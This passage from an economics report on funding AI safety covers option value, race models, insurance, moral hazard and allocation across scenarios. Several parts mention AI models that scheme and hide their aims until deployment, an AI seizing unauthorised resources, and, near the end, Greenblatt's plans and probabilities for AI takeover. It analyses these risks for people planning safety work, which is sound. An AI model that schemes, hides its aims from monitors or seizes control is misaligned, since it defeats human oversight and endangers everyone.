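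Buyers can also divide the purchase. Suppose $200 million of the capacity is slow to build, such as a chip design or the groundwork for a treaty, and the other $800 million would take a few months. If leaders act half the time, buying the slow part now and the rest after a warning has a net value of 0.05 × (20 − 0.8) − 0.2, or $0.76 billion. Buying everything now has a net value of zero, and so does waiting to buy any of it if the warning comes too late to build the slow part. It seems to me that funders would do better to consider the two parts separately than to make one yes-or-no decision on the whole capacity.

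Some parts of AI safety take a long time to build. A few months' warning would not help a government that had not started work on hardware-enabled mechanisms years earlier. Climate economists also weigh acting early against waiting. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

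In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) estimates the timing of safety research using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. A regulator promises to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Removing that excess means halving the danger almost six times, and each halving takes about 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

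On these numbers, a warning a year before the final model would be too late. Starting early also takes less away from development than it seems to, because computing power keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, a lab that spent its first year on safety could then follow its original development schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep using much of the rest for safety. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The scenario also starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a 2026 example from the AI Futures Project that is far above most of the survey estimates.

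### The same theory for and against regulation

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI bills. Regulators can act now or keep the option to act until they know more. A new rule gives up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to make up for the loss. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, since the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

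Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but they think the option to regulate later is one that governments have yet to buy. Their case rests on four assumptions: AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years; its abilities and risks are deeply uncertain; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and building the institutions for that oversight will take years. They would spend almost without limit, on the ground that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. Their main proposals are:

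- **Information.** Companies would report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts, with independent audits to follow. Employees could report serious dangers without retaliation even if no one had broken a law.
- **Expertise.** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, a legal basis and more money. Agencies would pay more for technical staff and could call on a reserve corps of private experts in an emergency.
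- **Security.** The government would set standards for protecting AI models from theft and could require its contractors to meet them.
- **Flexible law.** Agencies would keep legal definitions up to date, and Congress would not block state AI laws before it had a federal replacement.

These measures would place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

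The two essays disagree mainly about how long it takes to build the ability to respond. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is sound advice only if detection comes early enough for a response, and existing consumer law was not designed to stop a dangerous training run. Winter and Bullock have the better argument on this point, but their proposals would do more to warn a government than to help it act. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. Even a well-informed government might therefore need a new law before it could order a slowdown, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

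Leaving those powers out reduces the danger of needless action. Critics of capacity-building fear that regulators who are able to intervene will start to see reasons to do so. In the worked example, a 1 percent chance of a needless slowdown was enough to make the purchase a bad one. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected officials to keep that chance low. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, draw a more cautious lesson from the same theory. They would lean towards precaution because the harm could be near-existential, while treating each regulation as an investment that the government can later expand, revise or abandon.

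All of this assumes that waiting brings information. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that some harms come to light only when people use the technology. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit b and may also do damage d, which is larger than b. The prior probability of damage is μ, and δ is the weight on the second period. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any damage. If they can then stop using it, full adoption is worthwhile when

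**μ ≤ (1 + δ) × b ÷ (d + δ × b)**

The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus. Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and δ is 0.9. Without learning, adoption would make sense only if the chance of damage were below 25 percent. With learning, the limit rises to 39 percent, because adopters who see damage in the first period can stop before the second.

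If nobody can reverse adoption, full adoption makes sense under Gans's payoffs only up to a 15 percent chance of damage, and a limited trial up to about 28 percent. The case for delay is even stronger if researchers can learn about harms in a laboratory, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume in related work.

Gans mostly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, where society can observe the damage and respond. His argument doesn't apply when the first clear sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself. Scheming falls in between, because a model that hides its aims well may show them only in real use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and conclude that a regulator should cap how far the technology can advance in each period, then adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Going slowly preserves the ability to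 stop if later evidence is bad.

### Why a race can destroy the value of waiting

A company or country that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this can make even an enormous danger irrelevant to the decision. Two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Once one of them deploys, the payoffs are

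**leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I**

**follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D**

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, and S is the follower's share of the prize. D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country, and I is the leader's cost of deploying. A country races when leading is better than following. Both countries suffer the catastrophe, so the term with D is the same whether a country leads or follows, and it cancels out. A country therefore races whenever V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S) × π], however large D is.

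The following table uses invented numbers: deployment costs $1 trillion, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything (S = 0).

| AGI must be worth more than this for ... | Catastrophe costs each country $20 trillion | Catastrophe costs each country $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| a country to prefer leading to following | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| the leader to expect a gain | $6.25 trillion | $11.25 trillion |
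| both countries together to expect a gain | $11.25 trillion | $21.25 trillion |

If AGI is worth $4 trillion and a catastrophe costs $20 trillion, the leader expects to lose $1.8 trillion by deploying. It deploys anyway because the follower expects to lose $4 trillion. Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends heavily on what Tan means by waiting. The model compares leading and following at the same moment and the same level of safety, so waiting only means letting the rival deploy first. Yet Tan assumes that safety improves with time. Suppose both countries could wait a year, after which AGI would be 90 percent likely to be safe and each would have an even chance of deploying first. Each would expect to lose $0.7 trillion, which is better than deploying now. A country does better by waiting if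 it is more than 67 percent confident that its rival will wait too. If the catastrophe would cost $40 trillion, that threshold falls to 42 percent. So when waiting can make AGI safer, a larger catastrophe does encourage restraint. Tan does not price the option to wait, leaving that to future research.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also find that danger can restrain a race, even though a disaster in their models ends both firms' profits. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk. If they detect a stop too slowly, or strongly suspect that the other will never stop, they may race until disaster strikes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up and slow down at will. They always race when the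 risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and cannot sustain a permanent race when it is high. Restraint is harder if they can hide their most capable systems.

Which model fits better depends on how much better the winner does than the loser. Tan assumes that the loser gets close to nothing, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning profits and can catch up. If the first AGI would bring permanent dominance, the temptation to break an agreement at the last moment is much stronger. Tan expects this even with good monitoring. A country can be cautious when it sees that its rival is years away, but it may rush out an unsafe system when it sees that its rival is about to win.

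Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not stop the race. It might convince both countries that D is larger, but D cancels out. It could even make matters worse if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. A country that puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent has an extra reason to deploy first, worth 10 percent of D, and that reason grows as its estimate of D rises.

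This prediction is too strong. An accident may lower people's estimate of π, the probability that AI is safe, and the racing threshold depends on π. If π fell from 80 to 50 percent, the threshold in the example would rise from $1.25 trillion to $2 trillion. That is still too low to stop a race for a $4 trillion prize, but an accident could also make each country more confident that the other will wait. Accidents can change behaviour. OpenAI, for example, paused training in response to the July 2026 hacking incident.

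Tan's main remedy is to make the leader pay a penalty that the follower does not. For the leader to deploy only when both countries together would gain, the liability must be 2D, covering the harm to each. In the example that is $40 trillion. Tan proposes that the developer put up the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after an extinction, and concedes that no one could post that much. A smaller liability would still narrow the suicide region. Liability of D would be enough to stop the leader deploying at an expected loss to itself, though not to protect the follower. (The paper's first version, *The Suicide Region* (2025), had a formula that required no liability at all in a winner-takes-all race.)

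The required sum also depends on when the developer loses the money. In Tan's equations, the developer loses it only if the AI proves unsafe, but the text describes a deposit that the developer forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, even if the AI proves safe. A penalty that is certain can be smaller than one with a 20 percent chance of being imposed. In the example it would be $8 trillion, which is still beyond any plausible deposit. Sharing AGI's value would also work. If the follower were sure of receiving 44 percent of it, the leader would have no reason to deploy before deployment was in both countries' interest. However, the follower could rely on a promise of trillions of dollars only if there were a way to enforce it.

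### Writing the decision down in advance

An option is worth little if its holder won't exercise it. If-then commitments are meant to solve this problem by settling the decision early. Winter and Bullock define them as rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until outside testers have approved its safeguards. The company makes this promise before it knows how much money the model could earn.

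In the worked example, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that leaders act when they should is worth $0.2 billion, and each one-point increase in the chance that they act needlessly costs $0.19 billion. A more sensitive trigger that raised the chance of needed action from 50 to 80 percent and the chance of needless action from 1 to 3 percent would turn a loss of $0.19 billion into a gain of $0.03 billion. If the chance of needless action rose to 4 percent instead, the capacity would lose money again.

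Triggers are hard to write because a vague one, such as "unacceptable risk", lets the people who stand to lose from acting decide whether it has been met, while a precise one can go out of date. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, as Winter and Bullock recount, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Some rules are also harder to check than others. In Gan's comparison of pacing rules, inspectors could check a ban on training by looking at how a company uses its chips, but a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe requires someone to assess the risk itself.

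People who make a commitment can usually change it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three reasons a regulator might abandon a rule it once thought best. A company may change its behaviour to influence the next version. The regulator may learn that a possibility it was guarding against is no longer realistic, which is a good reason to revise. Or the technology may have advanced so far that the regulator no longer gains by following through. Their adaptive cap avoids these problems because at every stage it matches what the regulator would choose with the information then available. But the proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and puts society's interests first, and a government that fears losing a race may have other priorities.

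Even a clear rule that no one has revised can fail if each party waits for the others. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, all of them can keep their promises without anyone stopping. The trigger has to be something the companies don't decide themselves, such as a test result that an independent body announces to all of them at once.

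## What insurance economics says about preparing for rare disasters

The capacity to pause AI development is useful only if leaders decide to use it. An insurance payout doesn't depend on a decision like this, because the insurer owes the money once the loss occurs. Insurers can also charge careless customers more, which gives customers a reason to be careful. Both features would be useful in AI, but private insurance cannot cover the worst disasters.

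Extinction would leave nobody to pay a claim or receive one. Even a catastrophe that most people survived could cost more than any insurer has. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, guessed that an insurer might cover tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, while a bad pandemic could cost trillions.

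Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price, and a new and fast-changing technology doesn't have one, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the further difficulty that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and what it costs. With advanced AI, nobody has yet thought of some of the possible harms.

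### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

People who cannot insure against a loss can still spend money to reduce the risk. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. A stronger lock is self-protection against burglary, and sprinklers are self-insurance against fire.

Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, set out the mathematics. Suppose a person spends x dollars on prevention. Let G be the person's remaining wealth if no disaster happens and B the remaining wealth if one does, while u measures the satisfaction that wealth brings. With p as the probability of the disaster and L as the loss, the best level of spending satisfies one of these conditions:

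**self-insurance: −L′(x) × p × u′(B) = p × u′(B) + (1 − p) × u′(G)**

**self-protection: −p′(x) × [u(G) − u(B)] = p × u′(B) + (1 − p) × u′(G)**

The right side, which is the same in both, is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar, averaged over the two outcomes because the person pays whether or not the disaster happens. The left side is the benefit of spending that dollar. In self-insurance, the dollar makes the loss smaller, which helps only if the disaster happens, but that is when money is scarcest. In self-protection, it makes the fall from G to B less likely.

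For someone who values every dollar equally, the conditions simplify to −L′(x) × p = 1 and −p′(x) × L = 1. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would cost $100 billion, the last dollar spent on self-insurance should reduce the loss by $20, and the last dollar spent on self-protection should reduce the probability by 1 in 100 billion.

How the three examples of contingent safety work fit this scheme depends on the loss in question. Extinction has a fixed size, so almost all work against it is self-protection. (Refuges are an exception, because a few survivors would turn extinction into a smaller disaster.) For lesser losses the sorting is less tidy:

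- Hardware-enabled mechanisms are mostly self-protection, because they make it less likely that a country can cheat on a treaty unnoticed.
- Pause capacity is self-protection if governments use it before any harm occurs, and self-insurance if they use it after an accident to stop the damage spreading.
- Training a model not to scheme is self-protection. Monitoring that catches a scheming model early is closer to self-insurance.

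Halving the probability of a disaster and halving the loss it causes have the same effect on the average loss, so the formula p × e × L − c treats them alike. They differ for anyone who is risk-averse, meaning willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid a gamble.

### When caution means spending less

A more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance, provided it works reliably. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that such a person does not necessarily buy more self-protection. The paper, published in a journal in 1985, started a large literature.

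The table shows the most that two hypothetical people, each with $100,000, would pay to lower the probability of losing $90,000. One values every dollar equally, while the other is risk-averse. The risk-averse person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each halving of wealth lowers it by the same amount.

| Probability of the loss | Person who values every dollar equally | Risk-averse person |
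|---|---|---|
| Falls from 90% to 80% | $9,000 | about $2,450 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | $900 | about $2,070 |

When the loss is likely, the risk-averse person pays much less, because they still have an 80 percent chance of ending up with only $10,000 minus the cost of prevention, which is when each dollar matters most. When the loss is rare, the person will probably never face that situation, and the fear of it more than doubles what prevention is worth to them. Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that for one common type of preference, the effect reverses at a probability of exactly one half. The threshold can differ for other preferences.

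So the paradox is a weak objection to preparing for unlikely disasters. It matters more for people who think a catastrophe is likely, and only if they expect to survive it and need their money afterwards. Money has no use after extinction, so in that case the term p × u′(B) disappears, and greater risk aversion raises the best level of self-protection at any probability.

The timing of the payment also affects how much people spend on self-protection. Economists call people prudent if they save more when their future becomes riskier. If the payment and the risk fall in the same period, and the chance of loss is about one half, a prudent person spends less on self-protection than someone who values every dollar equally, because it is better to have the cash in hand. Courbage and colleagues report that Mario Menegatti found the opposite in 2009 for cases where the payment comes before the risk.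 Safety research fits his version better, since funders pay for it years before the danger it addresses.

A stronger reason for a cautious funder to hesitate is that the work may fail. Self-insurance that might not work offers some protection but adds the risk of wasting the money. In the worst outcome, the funder has paid to soften the disaster and still suffers it in full. Courbage and colleagues note that a more risk-averse person may spend less for this reason, and that nobody can be sure a precaution works until the loss happens. Pause capacity has this problem because nobody can test in advance whether governments will order a slowdown, even if engineers can test the monitoring equipment.

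### Losses with no clear upper limit

So far L has been a known number. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers the case where prior knowledge cannot put narrow limits on the damage. Scientists who are unsure of the basic numbers in their models have to average over all the values those numbers might take. This "fattens the tail" of the distribution, making extreme outcomes more probable than any single best guess would suggest, and new evidence does not fully remove this effect. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that under some conditions the expected loss then has no upper limit.

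As a simplified example, suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time a society's consumption halves, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds twice as much as the previous one to the expected value of an extra dollar, so the total grows without limit. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, each would add 40 percent as much as the previous one, and the total would be finite.

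The main objection, made by Nordhaus (2010), is that the theorem holds only under limited assumptions about uncertainty and risk aversion. Nordhaus adds that when those assumptions do hold, cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied. One doubtful assumption is that a dollar's value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, people would give up almost everything they own to avoid the slightest chance of death, and they don't. At the usual $10 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance that every American dies is worth only $3.4 billion.

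Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his argument than to its technicalities. Those ideas hold despite the objection. In the example with the fat tail, an analyst could get a finite answer by ignoring everything beyond the tenth halving, when consumption is about a thousandth of normal. Another analyst who stopped at the twentieth would get an answer about 1,000 times larger. An estimate of the loss from an unprecedented disaster can therefore depend mostly on where the analyst stops counting, and a funder should ask where that was.

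The theorem is less useful for deciding which projects to fund. If the expected loss is infinite, any project that removes a fixed fraction of it has infinite value, so a good $1 million project and a poor $1 billion one look equally worthwhile. Comparing them still requires an estimate of e.

### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

AI safety work also competes with efforts to prevent other disasters for the same money. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) argues that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost. This doesn't show up in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which evaluates each policy in isolation.

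Two disasters may each be worth averting alone but not together, partly because paying to avert one leaves people with less to spare for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society would give up at most 33 percent of its consumption to avert either disaster. After giving up that much for one, it would give up at most 33 percent of the remaining 67 percent for the other, for a total of 55 percent of its original consumption. If averting each disaster costs 30 percent of the original consumption, either is worth averting alone. Averting both would cost 60 percent, which is more than the society would give up, so it should avert one and live with the risk of the other.

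This matters for proposals on the scale of Jones's baseline recommendation to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on AI risk. Spending that much on each of six threats would take up 95 percent of GDP. A $1 billion programme is too small to change how much Americans value their remaining income, so the issue hardly matters there.

Remedies for independent extinction threats can instead make each other more valuable, because people saved from one threat have to survive the other to benefit. Suppose two such threats each have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, which leaves a 25 percent chance of surviving both. Removing one threat raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by 50. If each threat has a 5 percent chance, the gains are 4.75 and 5 points, so a funder with moderate estimates can ignore the difference. Shulman and Thornley's safer laboratories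 and detection network made each other less valuable because both acted on the same threat.

### Asking insurers to put a price on AI catastrophe

If private insurance covered AI disasters, premiums would reflect the market's estimate of the risk, and a developer could lower its premium by being safer. At the start of 2026, the available cover was much more limited. According to AI Frontiers, conventional insurance might be enough for harms such as copyright infringement, but the market could not offer liability cover for extreme ones, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages the power grid. Ordinary policies can compensate customers and reward a developer for fixing everyday faults. They give nobody a reason to pay for treaty verification or pause capacity, because neither would reduce the claims these insurers expect to pay.

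Carpenter and colleagues want to use insurers' skills even where no one sells a policy. They model their proposal on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the insurers work out the cost of property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

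In the AI version, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and send it to underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how often to expect such an event and how much it would cost. The agency would publish the story with the estimates, then start on another. Multiplying the yearly frequency by the average cost gives an expected yearly loss. For example, a $100 billion disaster expected once in 50 years adds $2 billion to the expected yearly loss. In the model, an analyst who doesn't go through this process notices each imaginable risk only with some probability. If that probability is 30 percent, the analyst will on average count $0.6 billion of the $2 billion.

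Carpenter and colleagues separate the storytellers, who write the scenarios, from the underwriters, who estimate their probabilities, so that a scenario isn't judged more likely because it is vivid. A frightening scenario can still receive a very low probability. They would repeat the process as long as another round yields enough improvement in the estimates, or useful enough new precautions, to justify its cost.

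The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, however, because in it insurers mainly estimate how large the losses would be. The sharpest disagreements about AI are over probability, and underwriters have no past cases to check their guesses against. The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero, which may not be true if all the underwriters have read the same forecasts. It also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out Weitzman's problem.

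The process would raise no money for prevention, but it could give funders better estimates of p and L. A detailed story of a disaster may also show at which step someone could have stopped it, which would be useful evidence about e. This evidence would cost little compared with the programmes it might redirect.

With catastrophe bonds, investors would stake money on the estimates. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money in a fund and receive a high yearly payment, but they lose some or all of their capital if a defined disaster occurs. An AI Frontiers article proposes that AI developers issue such bonds. Its rough guess is that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of the fund a year and would demand a yearly return of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold roughly $350 million to $500 million.

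Each developer's payment would also depend on an independent safety rating, but the savings from a better rating would be too small to finance much prevention. With a $500 million fund, each developer's share is $100 million. If a better rating cut the payment from 14 to 10 percent of its share, the developer would save $4 million a year and would spend no more than that to get the rating. AI Frontiers reports that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. It also suggests that the market could grow to $5 billion within years, which would raise the saving to $40 million, and that might be enough to influence a developer.

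The bonds have two other weaknesses. First, a major AI disaster would probably drag down the price of AI shares, so investors who held both would lose money on both at once. Hurricane bonds are attractive largely because hurricanes don't drag down share prices in this way. Second, the bonds need a definition of disaster that investors and victims can apply. Basing payouts on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised control of resources above some limit, would be quick, but the payout may not match the harm.

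AI Frontiers suggests that the bonds would make even extinction less likely, which might be true if the practices that earn a good rating also prevent the worst outcomes. But the price would not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors gain nothing by charging for a disaster after which nobody could collect. A developer could get a cheap bond by preventing smaller disasters, such as power cuts, without making extinction less likely.

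Cotton-Barratt discussed with Wiblin and Harris his proposal to require liability insurance for dangerous research, such as experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible. A researcher whose accident killed 500 million people could not feel 100 million times worse than one whose accident killed five, so conscience alone will not make researchers careful enough. An insurer with billions at stake would demand stricter safety standards and try to find out which ones work.

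An insurer considers losses only up to the most it can be made to pay. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but if the insurer's liability is capped at $100 billion, its expected payout is only $10 million. A premium based on that payout would charge the researcher for 1 percent of the expected harm. A developer racing to build AGI would pay for an even smaller share of the harm it might do, since the liability required in Tan's model is $40 trillion.

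As an alternative, Cotton-Barratt proposes that a government estimate the expected harm and charge that amount as a tax. A tax has no such cap and would raise $1 billion in this example, which could pay for prevention. But the expected harm is hard to estimate. Attempts to quantify the risk of the flu experiments differed by orders of magnitude, and officials who get the estimate wrong don't lose their own money, as an insurer would.

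### When safety work encourages more risk

Insurance can also make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of losing $1 billion and could halve that chance by spending $5 million. Without insurance, the precaution is worth buying because it saves the company $10 million on average. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the precaution saves the company nothing, so it doesn't buy it. But if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium by $10 million, the company does. Ehrlich and Becker, whom Healthcare Economist quotes, also concluded that insurance discourages self-protection by narrowing the gap between good and bad outcomes, but encourages it when the price of insurance falls as protection rises.

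Safety work funded by a philanthropy or government can have a similar effect on AI developers if they respond to safer technology by taking more risk. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. Its model has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and research cuts this to 4 percent. The developer now releases a model it would otherwise have held back, so the research has raised the risk from zero to 4 percent. With a developer that would have released the model anyway, the research lowers the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The research reduces risk overall if the chance of a release without it was more than 40 percent (4 ÷ 10).

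Outside money can also replace the developer's own safety spending. A company that wants to maximise profit will pay for safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a philanthropy does part of the safety work for free, the company can cut its own safety budget and spend the savings on developing its models faster.

Let k be the share of the funded work that the developer would have done anyway, and a the proportion by which extra risk-taking raises the expected loss. The expected benefit is then

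**p × L × [1 − (1 + a) × (1 − (1 − k) × e)]**

Applied to the $400 million programme from the start of the report, with a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion loss and an e of 20 percent, this gives:

| Work the developer would have done anyway (k) | Increase in expected loss from extra risk-taking (a) | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1,000 million | +$600 million |
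| 50% | None | $500 million | +$100 million |
| None | 10% | $600 million | +$200 million |
| 50% | 10% | $50 million | −$350 million |
| None | 25% | 0 | −$400 million |

Together, the two effects can do serious damage even when neither is large. If the developer would have done none of the work itself, extra risk-taking cancels the whole benefit once a reaches e ÷ (1 − e), which is 25 percent here. The threshold is lower for less effective work, at just over 5 percent when e is 5 percent.

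The best reply to the argument about risk-taking is that developers in a race will release their models anyway. In the example based on Tan's model, research that raised AGI's chance of being safe from 80 to 90 percent would lower how much AGI must be worth for a country to race from $1.25 trillion to $1.11 trillion. The research would set off a race only if AGI were worth between those two figures. If AGI were worth more, the research would make an existing race less dangerous. The reply is weaker for developers who hold back when they see danger, as OpenAI did after the July 2026 hacking incident.

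Outside money is more likely to replace a developer's own when the developer has good commercial reasons to do the work. Companies already want to stop their models from falsely claiming to have finished a task, so a grant for this may add little. A grant for verifying a treaty between the United States and China is less likely to replace company spending, because no company earns anything from that work. Mixed work is easier to fund because it has an everyday benefit, but that benefit is also a reason to suspect that someone else would have paid for the work. A funder who counts the benefit in b should estimate how much of it would have existed without the grant.

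Funders can also copy insurers who lower premiums for visible precautions. They could require a company to match a grant with new money of its own, or to commit in advance to a limit on risk. But a limit changes what the research achieves. If a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's model, a developer may use better safety methods to deliver technology sooner while leaving the monthly risk unchanged.

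A harder objection is that safety work may prevent the small accidents that persuade people to act. If better training had prevented the July incident, OpenAI would have had no reason to pause. But a developer that leaves faults in place in the hope of a useful accident can't control how large the accident will be. Tests that expose a fault before release can also alarm governments, without harming anyone, if the developer publishes the results as well as fixing the fault.

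The capacity to pause AI development also creates moral hazard, since leaders who believe they can stop at any time may be willing to take more risk. How much this matters depends on whether they are right. A pause mechanism that works may still be worth having even if it encourages somewhat more risk-taking, but one that looks reliable and fails when several governments have to use it together could leave everyone worse off than having none.

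## Dividing money among scenarios

Chips whose use can be verified matter most if governments want a treaty, while some defences against scheming matter most if companies race ahead without one. A funder with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. The split should depend on how much the money would achieve in each scenario as well as how probable the scenario is, so the shares need not match the probabilities.

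### Where the next dollar does the most good

Let p be the probability of a scenario, and R(x) the chance of catastrophe if that scenario occurs and everyone together has spent x dollars preparing for it. Then

**value of the next dollar = p × [−R′(x)]**

The term in brackets is how much one more dollar lowers the chance of catastrophe in that scenario. A funder should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each funded scenario reduces total risk by the same amount. Otherwise, moving a dollar from a scenario where it does less good to one where it does more would reduce total risk further. A scenario should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

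Suppose one scenario has a 5 percent probability and another has a 45 percent probability. Spending the first $100 million on the unlikely scenario would reduce the risk in that scenario by 2 percentage points, perhaps because nobody has worked on it. Spending it on the likely one would reduce the risk there by 0.1 points. Weighted by probability, the reductions are 0.10 points (0.05 × 2) and 0.045 points (0.45 × 0.1), so the unlikely scenario should get the money even though it is one-ninth as likely.

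It does not stay ahead forever. If each further $100 million removes half as much risk as the last, the second $100 million in the unlikely scenario is worth 0.05 points and the third only 0.025. After $200 million, the funder should switch to the likely scenario. With $500 million to spend, the options compare as follows:

| How the funder divides $500 million | Unlikely scenario | Likely scenario | Total risk removed (percentage points) |
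|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the likely scenario | 0 | $500 million | 0.087 |
| In proportion to probability | $50 million | $450 million | 0.145 |
| Everything on the unlikely scenario | $500 million | 0 | 0.194 |
| Last $100 million worth about the same in each | $300 million | $200 million | 0.243 |

Dividing the money in proportion to each scenario's probability would be best if each doubling of spending removed the same number of points in every scenario. In this case, this split loses about 40 percent of the achievable benefit.

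The best split also depends on what others have already spent. If they had already put $400 million into the unlikely scenario, the next $100 million there would remove only about 0.006 points, and the funder should put at least the first $300 million into the likely scenario. A small donor will often do best by funding a single scenario, because their money won't use up the good opportunities there.

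### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own seize control from people. It orders possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety.

| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years and very large investment |
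| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. After weighing the risks against the probabilities, he concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Under Plan C, the company would use its lead to reach the point where it can hand safety research over to AI systems it has some reason to trust. Under Plan D, the small team would get as much research as it could from the AI and try to make a similar handover plausibly safe.

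Estimates he and four co-authors made for a later project, *AI 2040*, help explain this choice. Greenblatt put the odds of its Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, at 28 percent, and the chance of takeover under that plan at 45 percent. Multiplying the two gives 12.6 percentage points of risk. None of the five put the odds of Plan A above 15 percent or its takeover risk above 30 percent, which makes 4.5 points at most. Removing all the danger from Plan A would therefore do less good than removing 36 percent of the danger from Plan D.

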